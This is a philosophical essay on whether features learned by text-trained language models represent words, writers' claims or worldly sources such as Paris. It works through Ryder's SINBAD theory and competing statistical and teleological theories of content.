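# Do features of language models represent the sources they were trained to predict? Ryder's SINBAD and related theories of content

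## The problem of what a learned internal state represents

A theory of mental content explains what makes an internal state of a mind or machine about one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed most of these theories for people and animals, to explain, for example, why a state in a frog's brain is about food or why a thought is about water. The same question applies to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are an unusual case because they can learn entirely from written text. One family of theories seems well suited to this case because it holds that the content of a learned state depends on whatever made the state's inputs predictable from one another.

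Researchers might find, in a model trained only on text, a pattern of activity that is strong on passages about Paris and weak on almost everything else. The pattern appears when the word "Paris" does, but also on passages that describe the Louvre and the Seine without naming the city. It might represent the word, or more broadly a way of writing in which certain words occur together. It might represent what writers say about Paris, including falsehoods. Or it might represent Paris itself, which the model has encountered only through text.

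The case is invented, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) also uses Paris as an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. For him, a representation stands for something else, and certain patterns in a neural network might stand for Paris, cats or happiness. This is narrower than the usage in AI research, where people often call any internal pattern of activity a representation.

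Which candidate the pattern represents determines what counts as a mistake. A passage about Paris, Texas, may well activate the pattern. The model has then misclassified the passage if the pattern represents the French capital, but not if it represents the word "Paris". When writers agree on a falsehood about the city, a state that matches what they say is accurate about the writers but inaccurate about the city.

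### What the model learns from, and what a feature is

In self-supervised training, the target is part of the data, so nobody has to label anything. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Measured in bits, the penalty is one if that probability was a half and three if it was an eighth. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numerical parameters to lower the average penalty.

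This objective is not defined in terms of cities, writers or truth. If some part of the model comes to vary with whether a passage is about Paris, it does so because this helps the model predict text. For example, after "the Louvre stands on the right bank of the", that part raises the probability of "Seine". A model trained only to predict text is a simpler case than most commercial chatbots, which developers usually train further on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. That training might give a theory of content more facts to use in determining what a state represents.

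The model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each token of a passage. Each list is a point in a space with one axis per number. A feature is a direction in that space along which the point's position varies with some property of the input, and the feature is strongly active when the point lies far along that direction. The Paris pattern is one such feature. Researchers look for features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary.

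### Carrying information is not yet representing

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as a cell, a unit or a direction in activation space. The content is what the state is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, explains that the word "vehicle" lets people discuss such an item without taking a stand on which content it carries, or whether it carries any. Machine-learning usage tends to lose this distinction. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that practitioners use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content, and he chooses the content sense. The vehicle sense is safer here, because defining a "Paris feature" as a feature about Paris assumes an answer to the question of what it represents.

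What researchers can measure directly is how much information a feature carries. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, its average surprise, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If someone tosses two fair coins separately, seeing the second doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the first, so their mutual information is zero. If someone tosses the first and lays the second down to match it, seeing the second removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is one bit. If the second matches only nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

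Now suppose someone tosses a third coin behind a screen and lays both visible coins down to match it. Each visible coin carries one bit of information about the hidden coin and one bit about the other visible coin, although neither visible coin affects the other. The measure therefore gives the same value for a common source as for that source's other effects, so a theory on which a state represents the source needs a further basis for that claim.

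There are two further reasons why carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. First, mutual information is symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke, whereas representation runs only one way. Second, things carry information about much that they don't represent. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would call it a map of the ink. Similarly, the philosopher Dan Ryder notes in *On thinking of kinds* (2006) that a tire gauge carries information about pressure, temperature and volume but represents only pressure.

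Yetman's remedy is to add conditions about use. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient but does not claim that they are necessary. He argues that language models meet them in some cases, since the models handle inputs that a memorised table of stimuli and responses could not cover. His argument supports the claim that the models have representations, but it does little to settle which of the three candidates is represented in the Paris case. The model only outputs tokens, and one can describe good continuations of a passage about Paris equally well as behaviour related to the words, the writer or the city. Yetman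 himself stays neutral on whether language models represent features of text or features of the wider world.

### Why a theory must leave room for error

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because anything that triggers a state is then part of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a piece of crumpled paper that blows down a street and looks, from the corner of the eye, like a cat. The paper causes the viewer's cat state, so under this theory the paper is part of what that state represents, and the viewer has made no mistake.

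If a state has a content, some conditions fit that content and others do not, and the state must be able to occur in conditions that do not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts and sentences, which can be false, with natural signs such as smoke, which cannot. If there is smoke in the forest, there was a fire, and smoke without fire would not be false smoke.

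Yetman partly disagrees. He doesn't include the possibility of misrepresentation among his conditions for being a representation, partly because a map that is wrong about everything except the highways is still useful to a driver who stays on them. But his point is about how to test whether something is a representation, and his example seems to presuppose what is at issue here, because the map is wrong about the side streets only because it has content that they fail to match.

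### Where content stays open

Suppose a certain state is triggered by cats and occasionally by a dog on a dark street. We could say that the state means *cat* and is wrong when the dog triggers it, or that it means *cat or dog-at-night* and is never wrong. The causes are the same on both readings, so they can't tell us which is correct. This is called the disjunction problem because the unwanted content contains an "or". The same problem arises for the Paris feature when it activates on mentions of Paris, Texas.

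The distality problem is to determine which link in a chain of causes an internal state represents. When someone sees a cat, the cat reflects light, the light produces a pattern on the retina, and the retina drives activity further into the brain. Each link carries information about the cat, and each is a candidate. The brain presumably represents the cat and not the retinal pattern, since people try to stroke the cat. A text-trained model has a longer chain, which runs from a city to the people who observed it, their beliefs, the sentences they wrote, the tokens, and finally the feature.

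Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines theories that determine a state's content using only a set of candidate causes and the probabilities that connect them with the state. It considers eight such theories, including one on which the content is whatever the state makes certain and another on which it is whatever the state confirms most strongly, and then 240 hybrids. Some handle the disjunction problem and some handle the distality problem, but none handles both. Roche and Sober are writing about perceptual beliefs, and they think one way of responding to the result has some promise. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that we can identify a feature's content from correlations alone.

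Another difficulty arises when two properties always occur together. Philosophers' standard example assumes that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. A state that is active for every creature with a heart is then also active for every creature with a kidney, so no case separates the two. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that hearts and kidneys have different causal powers, so a system can be sensitive to one and not the other. That reply works when the system has some causal contact with the difference, but text often blurs it. Journalists use "Paris" for both the city and the French government, and a model could encounter the two together in articles so regularly that predicting text about one is nearly the same as predicting text about the other.

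### Two standard answers

The informational answer comes from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to Dretske's (1983) *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the content of a signal is the condition at a source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. Given the signal and suitable background conditions, the probability of that condition must be one. This leaves no room for error, so Dretske required the strict link only during a learning period, after which a signal with a stray cause is false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from later use. He also objected that a fox the learner mistakes for a dog the day after training ends would have caused the same mistake the day before, so we could just as well say that the learner had acquired *dog or fox*. The first objection doesn't apply to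 a language model whose parameters no longer change, since its training has a definite end. The second still applies, because passages about Paris, Texas, would have activated the feature during training too, and probably did.

The teleological answer appeals to function. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a state can likewise be for indicating something even when that thing is absent. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that a state represents what it was recruited to indicate when it became a cause of some movement. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) focuses instead on the state's consumer, the system that uses it. On her theory, the state represents the condition that had to hold in the past for that use to bring the benefits that explain why such consumers exist. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving,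 but snapping fed its ancestors only when food was there, so the frog's state represents food. In a language model, the later layers that use a feature look like its consumers, and training looks like the process that selected them. Their past success required a good forecast of the next token, and it is not obvious that this involves what the feature seems to represent, such as a city, as directly as feeding a frog involves food.

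Function alone also tends to leave open whether a state represents a distant cause or a nearer link in the causal chain. Dretske raised the case of ocean bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down towards water without oxygen. The magnets may have the function of indicating that water, but one can equally say that their function is to indicate magnetic north, since they indicate the water by indicating north. Ryder raises the same problem for kinds of thing. If evolution or learning recruited a state because it indicated some kind, the local signs of the kind also helped to cause the recruitment, and he finds nothing in Dretske's theory, or in the basic version of Millikan's, that picks the kind over its signs. For the Paris feature, the local signs are words. To get past the signs to what lies behind them, Ryder proposes that a state of the right sort represents the source whose presence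 explains the state's success at prediction.

Two questions follow for models trained only to predict text. The first is whether this training gives their features definite contents. For example, is there a fact about whether a feature for Paris represents a word, what writers say, or a city? The second is what a feature represents when its possible sources were so correlated in training that one hardly ever occurred without the other.

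## Ryder's SINBAD theory: a unit represents the source that explains its predictive success

SINBAD (Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites) began as a hypothesis about how brain cells learn. Ryder and the neuroscientist Oleg Favorov proposed it in 2001 to explain how a cell in the cerebral cortex comes to respond to only one sort of thing in the world. Ryder then built a theory of content on the hypothesis, first in his dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), and then in later papers. Someone can accept the hypothesis about what cells come to respond to and still doubt the theory of what they represent.

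The hypothesis relies on properties coming in clusters. Animals with beaks usually have feathers, and clear liquids that come out of taps usually dissolve salt. Ryder calls whatever explains such a cluster a "source of correlation". Water is one, because its molecular structure explains why its properties go together. Cats are another, because they share an ancestry, and so are iMacs, because Apple made them to the same plan. Events such as Halloween, individual people and individual objects can also be sources of correlation.

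### The learning rule

The cells are pyramidal cells, which make up 70 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. Each has several principal dendrites, branching trees that grow out of the cell body and receive thousands of connections from other neurons. Each dendrite combines its inputs into a single level of activity, which it passes to the cell body. The activity levels of all the dendrites together determine the cell's output.

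Under the SINBAD rule, each dendrite on a cell adjusts its connection strengths so that it tends to contribute as much to the cell's output as each of the others. If a cell has five dendrites, each moves towards supplying one fifth of the output, whatever inputs arrive. Ryder often writes that the dendrites "try" to match, but he adds that this is only a brute causal tendency. A cell's matching success is the degree to which its dendrites have learned to contribute equally.

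The rule is easiest to see in a cell with two dendrites, each of which should supply half the output. Two dendrites connected to the same detector will always match if they pass its signal on unchanged. But dendrites usually receive different inputs. Suppose one is connected to a green ball detector and the other to a whistle detector, and both detectors go off at once. Each dendrite passes on 40 units, so the cell's output is 80, and the rule changes nothing because the dendrites match exactly.

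But the ball and the whistle coincided by chance. The next time, there is a ball and no whistle, so the first dendrite supplies all 40 units of output and the second supplies none. The rule weakens the first dendrite's connection to the ball detector. It would also strengthen any active connection on the second dendrite, but there isn't one. No adjustment will make these two dendrites match consistently, because neither input predicts the other.

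The result changes if the first dendrite also receives input from a beak detector and the second from a feather detector. Beaks and feathers do predict each other, so those two connections grow stronger while the ball and whistle connections fade to nothing. The dendrites' activity comes to match, and the cell as a whole responds to birds. This happens without anyone labelling anything as a bird, because birds are the reason beaks and feathers occur together.

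Ryder's last example shows that a source can produce a correlation between combinations of inputs even when no single input to one dendrite reliably predicts an input to the other. One dendrite receives signals from a bird detector and a George Washington detector, and the other from a roundness detector and a silveriness detector. The first dendrite can learn to be active when exactly one of its detectors is on (bird XOR George Washington), and the second only when both of its detectors are on (round AND silvery). American quarters have traditionally shown Washington on one face and an eagle on the other, so a view of either face satisfies both conditions. The dendrites match, and the cell responds to quarters. The example is fanciful, since a live sparrow also satisfies the first condition.

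In a real cortex, most of a cell's inputs come from other cortical cells, which are tuning to their own sources. A cell may start with one faint correlation, which Ryder calls a seed, and then pick up further signs of the same source. The resulting connections let the network fill in missing information. For example, a cell tuned to tigers can become active when only a twitching tail or a footprint is in view.

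### Agreement between separate inputs as an objective

The computer scientist Olcay Kursun (2004), in *Sinbad Automation Of Scientific Process*, wrote the rule out for a cell with two dendrites. If their outputs are D₁ and D₂, the cell's output is A = D₁ + D₂, and each dendrite has an error equal to a training signal T minus twice its own output:

δ₁ = T − 2D₁ and δ₂ = T − 2D₂

T is mostly A. Substituting A for T gives δ₁ = D₂ − D₁ and δ₂ = D₁ − D₂, so each dendrite is trained only to match the other. But two dendrites that always gave the same constant output would match perfectly and carry no information. Kursun therefore adds terms to T that hold the average output near zero and push the output to vary. He also makes each dendrite a small neural network with a hidden layer, trained by backpropagation, which traces an error back through a network to adjust each connection. The hidden layer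 lets the dendrite compute combinations such as XOR.

Kursun demonstrated the method on a hidden photograph. He started with two random images, numbers 1 and 4, and a picture of bushes and grass, number 5. He then made image 2 by mixing images 1 and 5, one pixel at a time:

v₂ = v₁ + v₅ − 2v₁v₅

Each v is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula is XOR if every value is 0 or 1. He made image 3 from images 4 and 5 in the same way. One dendrite received the pixels of images 1 and 2, and the other received those of images 3 and 4. Neither dendrite received image 5, which is invisible to the eye in the mixtures, but it was the only thing the two pairs had in common. The cell's output came to approximate image 5 closely. Kursun reports that linear factor analysis cannot solve this problem and that two nonlinear methods also failed.

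This much power might be a drawback in a theory of the brain. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, the psychologist Marius Usher (2004) argues that the cortex is unlikely to use an algorithm that learns categories too complex for people and animals to learn. He wants researchers to compare the network's learning with that of infants.

Favorov and Kursun (2025), in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns*, state the objective in a more general form. Let x be the inputs to a cell's own part of the cortex, and let c be the features that surrounding parts have extracted, which they call the context. The cell should choose the function f of its own inputs that correlates best with some function g of the context:

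f\* = argmax over f of [ max over g of corr( f(x), g(c) ) ]

Here corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the bird example, f picks out beaks and g picks out feathers. Favorov and Kursun add the constraint that a cell's feature should not correlate too strongly with its neighbours' features, since otherwise all the cells would end up with the same feature.

Minimizing the average squared difference between the two outputs is equivalent here to maximizing their correlation, r. If both outputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one, that difference equals 2(1 − r).

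The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton, *Self-organizing neural network that discovers surfaces in random-dot stereograms*. Their method, Imax, gives separate parts of the data to separate networks and trains them to maximise the mutual information between their outputs. SINBAD instead minimises the squared difference between the outputs. In a random-dot stereogram the dots in each patch are random, but neighbouring patches usually belong to the same surface, so networks that look at different patches can predict each other's outputs by extracting the depth of the surface. According to Kursun, Imax needs restrictive assumptions about the outputs to compute the mutual information, which SINBAD avoids. But he adopts Becker and Hinton's reasoning about sources, which is that if functions of separate inputs are highly correlated, something must be responsible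 for the correlation.

That reasoning depends on the inputs being separate. Favorov and Kursun point out that two sets of inputs can also share information because the same neurons feed into both. The common source is then inside the brain and gives the cell no information about the outside world. Favorov and Kursun avoid this by taking the context from regions that receive input from different parts of the image. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't easily meet this requirement because their parts draw on heavily overlapping inputs.

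### A later model trained on photographs

Favorov no longer thinks that the brain implements the original SINBAD mechanism. He and Kursun still describe SINBAD cells as very powerful at finding hidden regularities, but consider the cells biologically unfeasible for two reasons. Signals travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, but their strength doesn't vary as an error signal's would have to. The design also requires the inputs to different dendrites to be completely separate, which anatomists don't observe.

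Their replacement has the same objective but uses a different mechanism. It models a small column of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. A first layer of cells transforms the image nonlinearly, so that a second layer only has to compute weighted sums. Each cell in the second layer has two branches. The basal branch receives the transformed image from the cell's own region, and the apical branch receives context from 18 surrounding regions. Each branch strengthens or weakens its connections according to how well each input correlates with the other branch's output, so the model doesn't have to transmit an error signal.

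Favorov and Kursun trained the model on patches from 100 photographs and texture images. Before they trained the second layer, they used a standard algorithm to calculate which features of a patch can be predicted from its surroundings. They found about 15 independent features, seven of them strongly predictable and the rest weakly. A set of 5,000 photographs gave mostly the same features. They then trained 150 cells in the second layer, and all of them became tuned to predictable features. About 80 per cent of the cells responded to the orientation of a pattern regardless of its exact position, and 20 per cent were also sensitive to position. These proportions are similar to those in real visual cortex.

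They also trained a version of the model in which both branches of each cell received the same input, which is the trivial case of Ryder's two-dendrite cell. The results were much poorer, with cells that were badly tuned to orientation and whose responses depended on where a pattern fell. So the useful features came from agreement between separate inputs, not from agreement alone.

The trained cells also grouped patches by texture. The researchers showed the model many patches from each of 13 textures. Second-layer responses to different patches of the same texture had an average squared correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.03 in the first layer. The model had received no labels identifying each patch's texture.

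These findings support part of Ryder's theory, that a plausible cortical mechanism can extract regularities that reflect something beyond the immediate input. But the researchers had already calculated the predictable features that served as context to guide the cells, so the simulation doesn't show that a whole sheet of untrained cells could find them together. The images were also static, and the features concerned orientation and texture rather than objects such as birds and quarters.

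The results also don't match Ryder's picture of one cell for each source. Every cell in the second layer became sensitive to all of the 11 most predictable features, and differed from its neighbours only in which features raised its activity and which lowered it. Favorov and Kursun write that without pressure to differ, all of the cells would have tuned to the single most predictable feature, the overall intensity of stimulation. The 11 features are axes that an algorithm chose to describe the data, so they need not correspond to 11 separate things in the world. A cell that mixes them could still follow one source, but nothing in the results shows that it does. If sources correspond to patterns across many cells, the vehicle of content is a pattern or a direction instead of a cell. Researchers also think of features in language models this way.

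In *Models in the Brain*, an outline for a book, Ryder treats SINBAD as one tentative proposal about how the cortex works. He thinks many different learning rules and physiological mechanisms could implement the basic idea, so the failure of the original mechanism doesn't refute his theory of content. The theory requires a system that learns by finding agreement among different signs of the same source, and that exists because this way of learning is useful.

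### From learning to content

A cell that responds to birds carries information about feathers as well as birds. Ryder uses the idea of a model to get from information to content. The relations among a model's parts mirror the relations among the parts of something else. Mirroring isn't enough for representation, since a rock that happens to have the exact shape of Charles Lindbergh's aeroplane, the *Spirit of St. Louis*, doesn't represent it, while a model aeroplane does because it is supposed to have that shape. Ryder adds that a model must have a use, such as filling in missing information or guiding action.

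The brain's models mirror how things vary together, not how they are laid out in space. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, another of Ryder's papers, illustrates this with a kitchen sink that has a hot and a cold knob. A model of the sink has an element for each knob's position, one for the water's temperature and one for its flow. If someone sets the knob elements to match the real knobs, the temperature element takes on the right value, so they can tell how hot the water is without touching it. They can also work backwards from the temperature they want to the knob positions.

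Ryder uses an imaginary machine, the automatic scale modeler, to explain what makes something a model of one thing and not another. The machine makes a mould of an object put into it, shrinks the mould, injects a substance that hardens, and ejects a small replica. If the machine moves around copying whatever it comes across, nobody has to intend a replica to be of a particular thing. A replica of the *Spirit of St. Louis* is still a model of that aeroplane, because the aeroplane was its template, the object the machine copied.

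What the replica represents also depends on the machine's design principles. The machine is designed to copy shape, so the replica's shape represents the aeroplane's shape. The replica's density represents nothing, even if it happens to match the aeroplane's exactly. The design principles also allow for error. If a rock falls in through the output door and leaves a lump on the wing, the result is an inaccurate model of the *Spirit of St. Louis*. It isn't an accurate model of an aeroplane with a lump, or of the rock, because the rock didn't affect the replica in the way that templates are supposed to.

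Ryder takes the cortex to be a machine of this general type. Evolution supplied its design principles, and learning makes particular models from particular templates. The division matters because evolution can't have given anyone a state whose specific function is to represent the rules of chess. Dretske and others had used reward and punishment to explain how learned states get their functions, but people acquire many new representations just by observing. In Ryder's theory, a cell's specific function comes from the machine's general function and the cell's own history. The theory therefore suits models that learn by prediction, since they get nothing like a reward for recognising Paris.

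The design principle of a SINBAD cell is that a source of correlation should bring about matching between its dendrites. The cell therefore represents only the source of correlation that actually helped it reach its current degree of matching. To identify that source, we would go through everything that has ever activated the cell and check whether each thing's correlated properties helped the dendrites to match. Whatever helped is the template. Other things may have activated the cell, and may still do so, without being part of what it represents.

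When it's unclear which property of a thing affected a cell, Ryder uses counterfactuals to identify it. Suppose a scarlet patch activates a cell. If a patch of another shade of red would also have activated it, but a blue patch would not, then the property that made the difference was redness, rather than being scarlet in particular or being coloured in general.

### Cats, dogs and equivocal cells

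Ryder's main example is a cell with five dendrites that has been gradually tuning to cats. A dog activates it, because dogs look like cats in some conditions. Three of the dendrites match and two don't. The learning rule changes the connections on one of the two so that it responds more to dogs in those conditions and less to cats. This lowers the cell's matching success, because the dendrite has moved away from the function that had begun to agree with the others. Later encounters with cats move the dendrite back toward that function.

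The dog changed the cell's connections, but it doesn't help explain why the dendrites now match as well as they do. It is like the rock in the scale modeler. The cell therefore represents cats, and when a dog activates it again, the cell misrepresents the dog as a cat.

Ryder's rule improves on Dretske's theory, which had trouble with Fodor's case of the fox mistaken for a dog. Under Ryder's rule, a cause can count as stray even during learning if it didn't contribute to the success of learning. Ryder discusses brains, not language models, but one could extend the rule to the Paris feature. Passages about Paris, Texas, would fall outside the feature's content if they pulled the feature away from the state in which it now helps prediction.

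If the cat cell had been exposed to many more dogs, it might have permanently tuned to dogs instead. At some point cats would have stopped explaining its matching success, and it would then represent dogs. Alternatively, cats and dogs might each come to explain part of its success. Ryder calls such a cell equivocal. It represents both kinds as if they were one, like a person who has met identical twins and thinks they are the same person. Ryder counts this as a fault because it leads to bad inferences. Someone who confuses the twins, for example, will expect both to understand Dutch if one speaks it.

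So *cat or dog* is sometimes the right content, but the theory needs to assign it only when the cell really has confused two sources. This is difficult because contributions to success come in degrees. Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, and a dog in poor light might make four of the five dendrites match, or all five. Perhaps one encounter in a hundred was with a dog, and those encounters slightly improved the matching on balance. *On thinking of kinds* doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to make a cell equivocal. One could add to the rule that content also comes in degrees, or that the cell represents only its main source, but these additions would assign different contents to the same cell.

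### Why kinds and not their signs

Ryder thinks Dretske's theory has trouble explaining why a state represents a kind rather than the kind's local signs. The same problem arises for the bird cell. It detects birds only through beaks and feathers, so Ryder needs to explain why it represents birds rather than those features.

His answer concerns why evolution would have built cells like this. A simpler brain could learn associations between pairs of things, such as flashes and booms. According to Ryder, SINBAD has two advantages over this, and both depend on sources. First, a source has many signs, so a cell tuned to it has many independent ways of detecting it and can do without some of them. Second, once a cell has learned a few of a source's properties, it can learn others more easily, because the same source will keep producing them. If evolution selected the machinery because of how it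 interacts with sources, then the function of its cells is to correspond to sources. The cell that responds to beaks and feathers uses them to perform its function, which is to correspond to the kind that unites them.

One might turn Ryder's own objection to Dretske against this argument. The advantages that Ryder describes arise because properties cluster, and a brain would benefit from reliable clusters even if no common source produced them. One could therefore say that evolution selected the cortex for tracking clusters of signs, in which case the cell represents the cluster.

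I think the second advantage gives Ryder a reasonable reply. The set of signs that a cell relies on changes as it learns. It may start with beaks and feathers, then add nests and a type of song, and drop beaks if they are usually out of view. The kind explains why the cell keeps finding new signs, because it produces both the signs the cell has found and those it hasn't. No particular set of signs explains this. The reply is weaker for a cell that has stopped learning or relies on a short, fixed list of signs. For such a cell, the kind and the cluster explain its success about equally well.

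Similarly, at the near end of the causal chain, Ryder claims in the outline of *Models in the Brain* that SINBAD representations typically aren't about the stimulation of the senses. The learning rule suggests why. Light falling on one part of the retina affects one set of inputs, and light falling on another part affects another set. The cat that reflected the light explains why the two sets agree, but the light on either part alone does not.

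How far back the explanation should go is less clear. Quarters explain why round, silvery things have Washington on them, but so do the mint's design and the people who approved it. Ryder takes the source to be the kind, quarters, and holds that their shared design makes them a kind. That seems right for coins, but the learning rule alone doesn't determine that the explanation should stop there.

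### Usher's objection that evolution is redundant

Usher accepts that a SINBAD cell could come to respond to kinds, but he thinks Ryder should drop the appeal to evolution. He points out that philosophers introduced biological functions to settle what particular states represent, and put up with several problems in return. But in Ryder's theory, evolution gives the cortex only a general function of prediction, and the learning mechanism settles the particular contents.

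Usher quotes Ryder's argument that a cell is supposed to make reliable predictions, and that corresponding to some kind K is "the only reason the cell yields reliable predictions". Usher objects that if the cell's random initial connections had been different, it could have tuned to another kind, L, and predicted equally well about L. Since the cell can predict in both cases, he concludes that this ability can't be what makes it represent K. He thinks it more plausible that cells simply correspond to the things they causally interacted with during learning.

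Ryder's other texts provide the means to answer this objection. Part of it rests on confusing what explains the cell's actual success with what would have explained it in other circumstances. If you get to work on time because you caught the 8:15 train, the train explains your punctuality even if the 8:20 would have done just as well. Likewise, K can explain why this cell predicts reliably even though L might have explained it instead. The scale modeler would have worked equally well on a different aeroplane, but its replica is still of the one that went in. Ryder can therefore agree with Usher that the general function doesn't determine whether the cell represents K or L, and hold that the cell's history does.

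But a cell's history alone doesn't determine its content. The cat cell causally interacted with a dog during learning, and with whiskers and fur, so on Usher's wording it should correspond to them too. Ryder uses what the cell is supposed to do to decide which parts of its history count. Usher excludes the dog differently, by also requiring a cell's activity to share more information with its content than with anything else.

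*Teleosemantics and Swampman* argues for keeping history in any case. Swampman is an imaginary molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Donald Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Suppose that one of Davidson's internal models is equally accurate about elms and beeches. If we find that elms were the template when he acquired it, we can conclude that he has some false beliefs about elms. Swampman has the same structure in his brain but no template for it, so nothing makes it about elms instead of beeches. Ryder infers that Swampman's states have no determinate content, although for practical purposes we can assign them contents according to how he applies them. Usher finds it implausible that Swampman means nothing by his words, and many philosophers agree.

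The Swampman case doesn't settle whether evolution matters, because he lacks a history of learning as well as an evolutionary history. A better test would be a SINBAD network that comes together by accident and then spends several years among cats. It has templates, and its dendrites match because of cats. If Ryder insists on evolution, he has to say that the network represents nothing, since nothing designed it to match. But we could separate the cats from the stray dog by asking which of them improved the matching, and the answer would depend only on the learning rule and the network's history. I think Usher is right that evolution isn't needed to separate them.

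Evolution does more in two other parts of the theory. It is meant to explain why a cell that responds to a dog has made an error rather than just done something unusual, and it supports the argument that cells represent kinds rather than signs. Language models have no evolutionary past, but Ryder allows the design of a model-building machine to be intentional, as it is for the scale modeler, and engineers did design these models. But engineers train them on next-token prediction because it lowers the average penalty on text, and they needn't have chosen that procedure for its ability to find the sources behind the words. To extend Ryder's argument to language models, one would have to show that their success at prediction depends on those sources as a SINBAD cell's success does.

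## Theories that drop training history: present dependence and future correction

Ryder's theory makes content depend on a cell's past, so two cells that respond identically could represent different things. Usher and the philosopher Chris Eliasmith instead base content on what a state depends on now, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner bases it on how the system would correct that state in future. The choice matters for a language model because its learned parameters, called weights, usually stay fixed once training ends.

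### Content from what a state depends on now

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever happens to have caused it this time. A simple ratio measures how strongly a state R depends on a candidate S:

M(R, S) = P(R | S) / P(R) = P(S | R) / P(S)

P(R) is how often the state occurs overall, and P(R | S) is how often it occurs when S is present. If the ratio P(R | S)/P(R) is above one, the state is more likely when S is present. Eliasmith (2000) uses this ratio in *How Neurons Mean* and calls it mutual information. Strictly, mutual information is the average of the ratio's logarithm over every combination of state and candidate, present or absent.

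Usher's rule for using such measures is to compare P(R | S) across objects to find which object a given state represents, and to compare P(S | R) across states to find which state best represents a given object. Each comparison gives the same ranking as the ratio, because P(R) is constant in the first and P(S) is constant in the second.

Suppose an animal meets only cats and dogs, in good light or poor light, and the four cases are equally common. One of its brain cells fires at these rates:

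| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Averaged over the two kinds of light, the cell fires for 67.5 per cent of cats and 16 per cent of dogs. If cats and dogs are the only candidates, it represents cats, and it makes an error when a dog in poor light sets it off. Dogs cause about one firing in five, even though the cell isn't malfunctioning. Usher counts this as an advantage over theories that trace errors to malfunction, because he thinks noise is part of how a healthy brain works.

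Errors can even outnumber correct responses. Eliasmith considers a bird with an internal alarm for cats, and proves that the alarm depends more on cats than on their absence exactly when P(alarm | cat) is greater than P(alarm | no cat), however rare cats are. Suppose a cat is present 1 per cent of the time, and the alarm goes off in 90 per cent of those cases and in 60 per cent of the others. More than 98 per cent of alarms are then false, but the alarm still represents cats.

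Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, separates a state's referent, the object it is about, from the properties the state ascribes to that object. The referent is the set of causes, excluding those inside the nervous system, on which the state has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". To find the referent on one occasion, we apply the same rule to the conditions of that occasion. If a cat in the dark triggers someone's dog state, the referent on that occasion is the cat. But the state's dependence across all conditions determines which properties it ascribes, so it wrongly ascribes a dog's properties to the cat.

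### Cats, or cats in good light?

Ryder objects that theories of this type assign the wrong content. A cell for a kind K correlates better with K in ideal conditions than with K in general, so these theories imply that the cell represents "K in ideal conditions" rather than K.

The example supports his claim. The cell fires for 95 per cent of cats in good light and 67.5 per cent of all cats, so the ratio M is 2.28 for "cat in good light" and 1.62 for "cat". Mutual information gives the same ranking. Firing carries roughly 0.31 bits of information about whether there is a cat in good light and 0.21 bits about whether there is a cat.

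With the ratio, this happens whenever light makes any difference to how the cell responds to cats. The firing rate for cats is an average of the rates in good and poor light, so it is lower than the higher of the two. The theory avoids the disjunction problem in the same way, since "cat or dog" scores lower than "cat" by averaging the cell's strong response to cats with its weak response to dogs. But "cat" is equivalent to "cat in good light or cat in poor light", so the same reasoning also excludes cats in poor light.

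Average mutual information, the standard measure, favours "cat in good light" less strongly, because on that reading every response to a cat in poor light is a false alarm. If the cell fired for 55 per cent of cats in poor light rather than 40, the two candidates would roughly tie at 0.27 bits. At 80 per cent, "cat" would score 0.41 bits and "cat in good light" only 0.21. So on this measure, Ryder's claim that the ideal-conditions candidate always correlates better is too strong. Still, it would be strange if a cell stopped representing cats and began to represent cats in good light because the animal's night vision got slightly worse. The measure also can't distinguish "cat" from "no cat", because any response carries the same amount of information about both. We would need the ratio, or something like it, to distinguish them.

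Usher and Eliasmith could reply that "cat in good light" isn't a proper candidate. Usher's candidates are items such as natural kinds and individuals, and he compares them in a neutral context, assuming that circumstances favouring one candidate balance those favouring another. On this reading, light is part of the context. His second comparison, between different states for one object, could count against "cat in good light" only if the animal had a separate cell that responded only to cats in good light, and most animals presumably don't.

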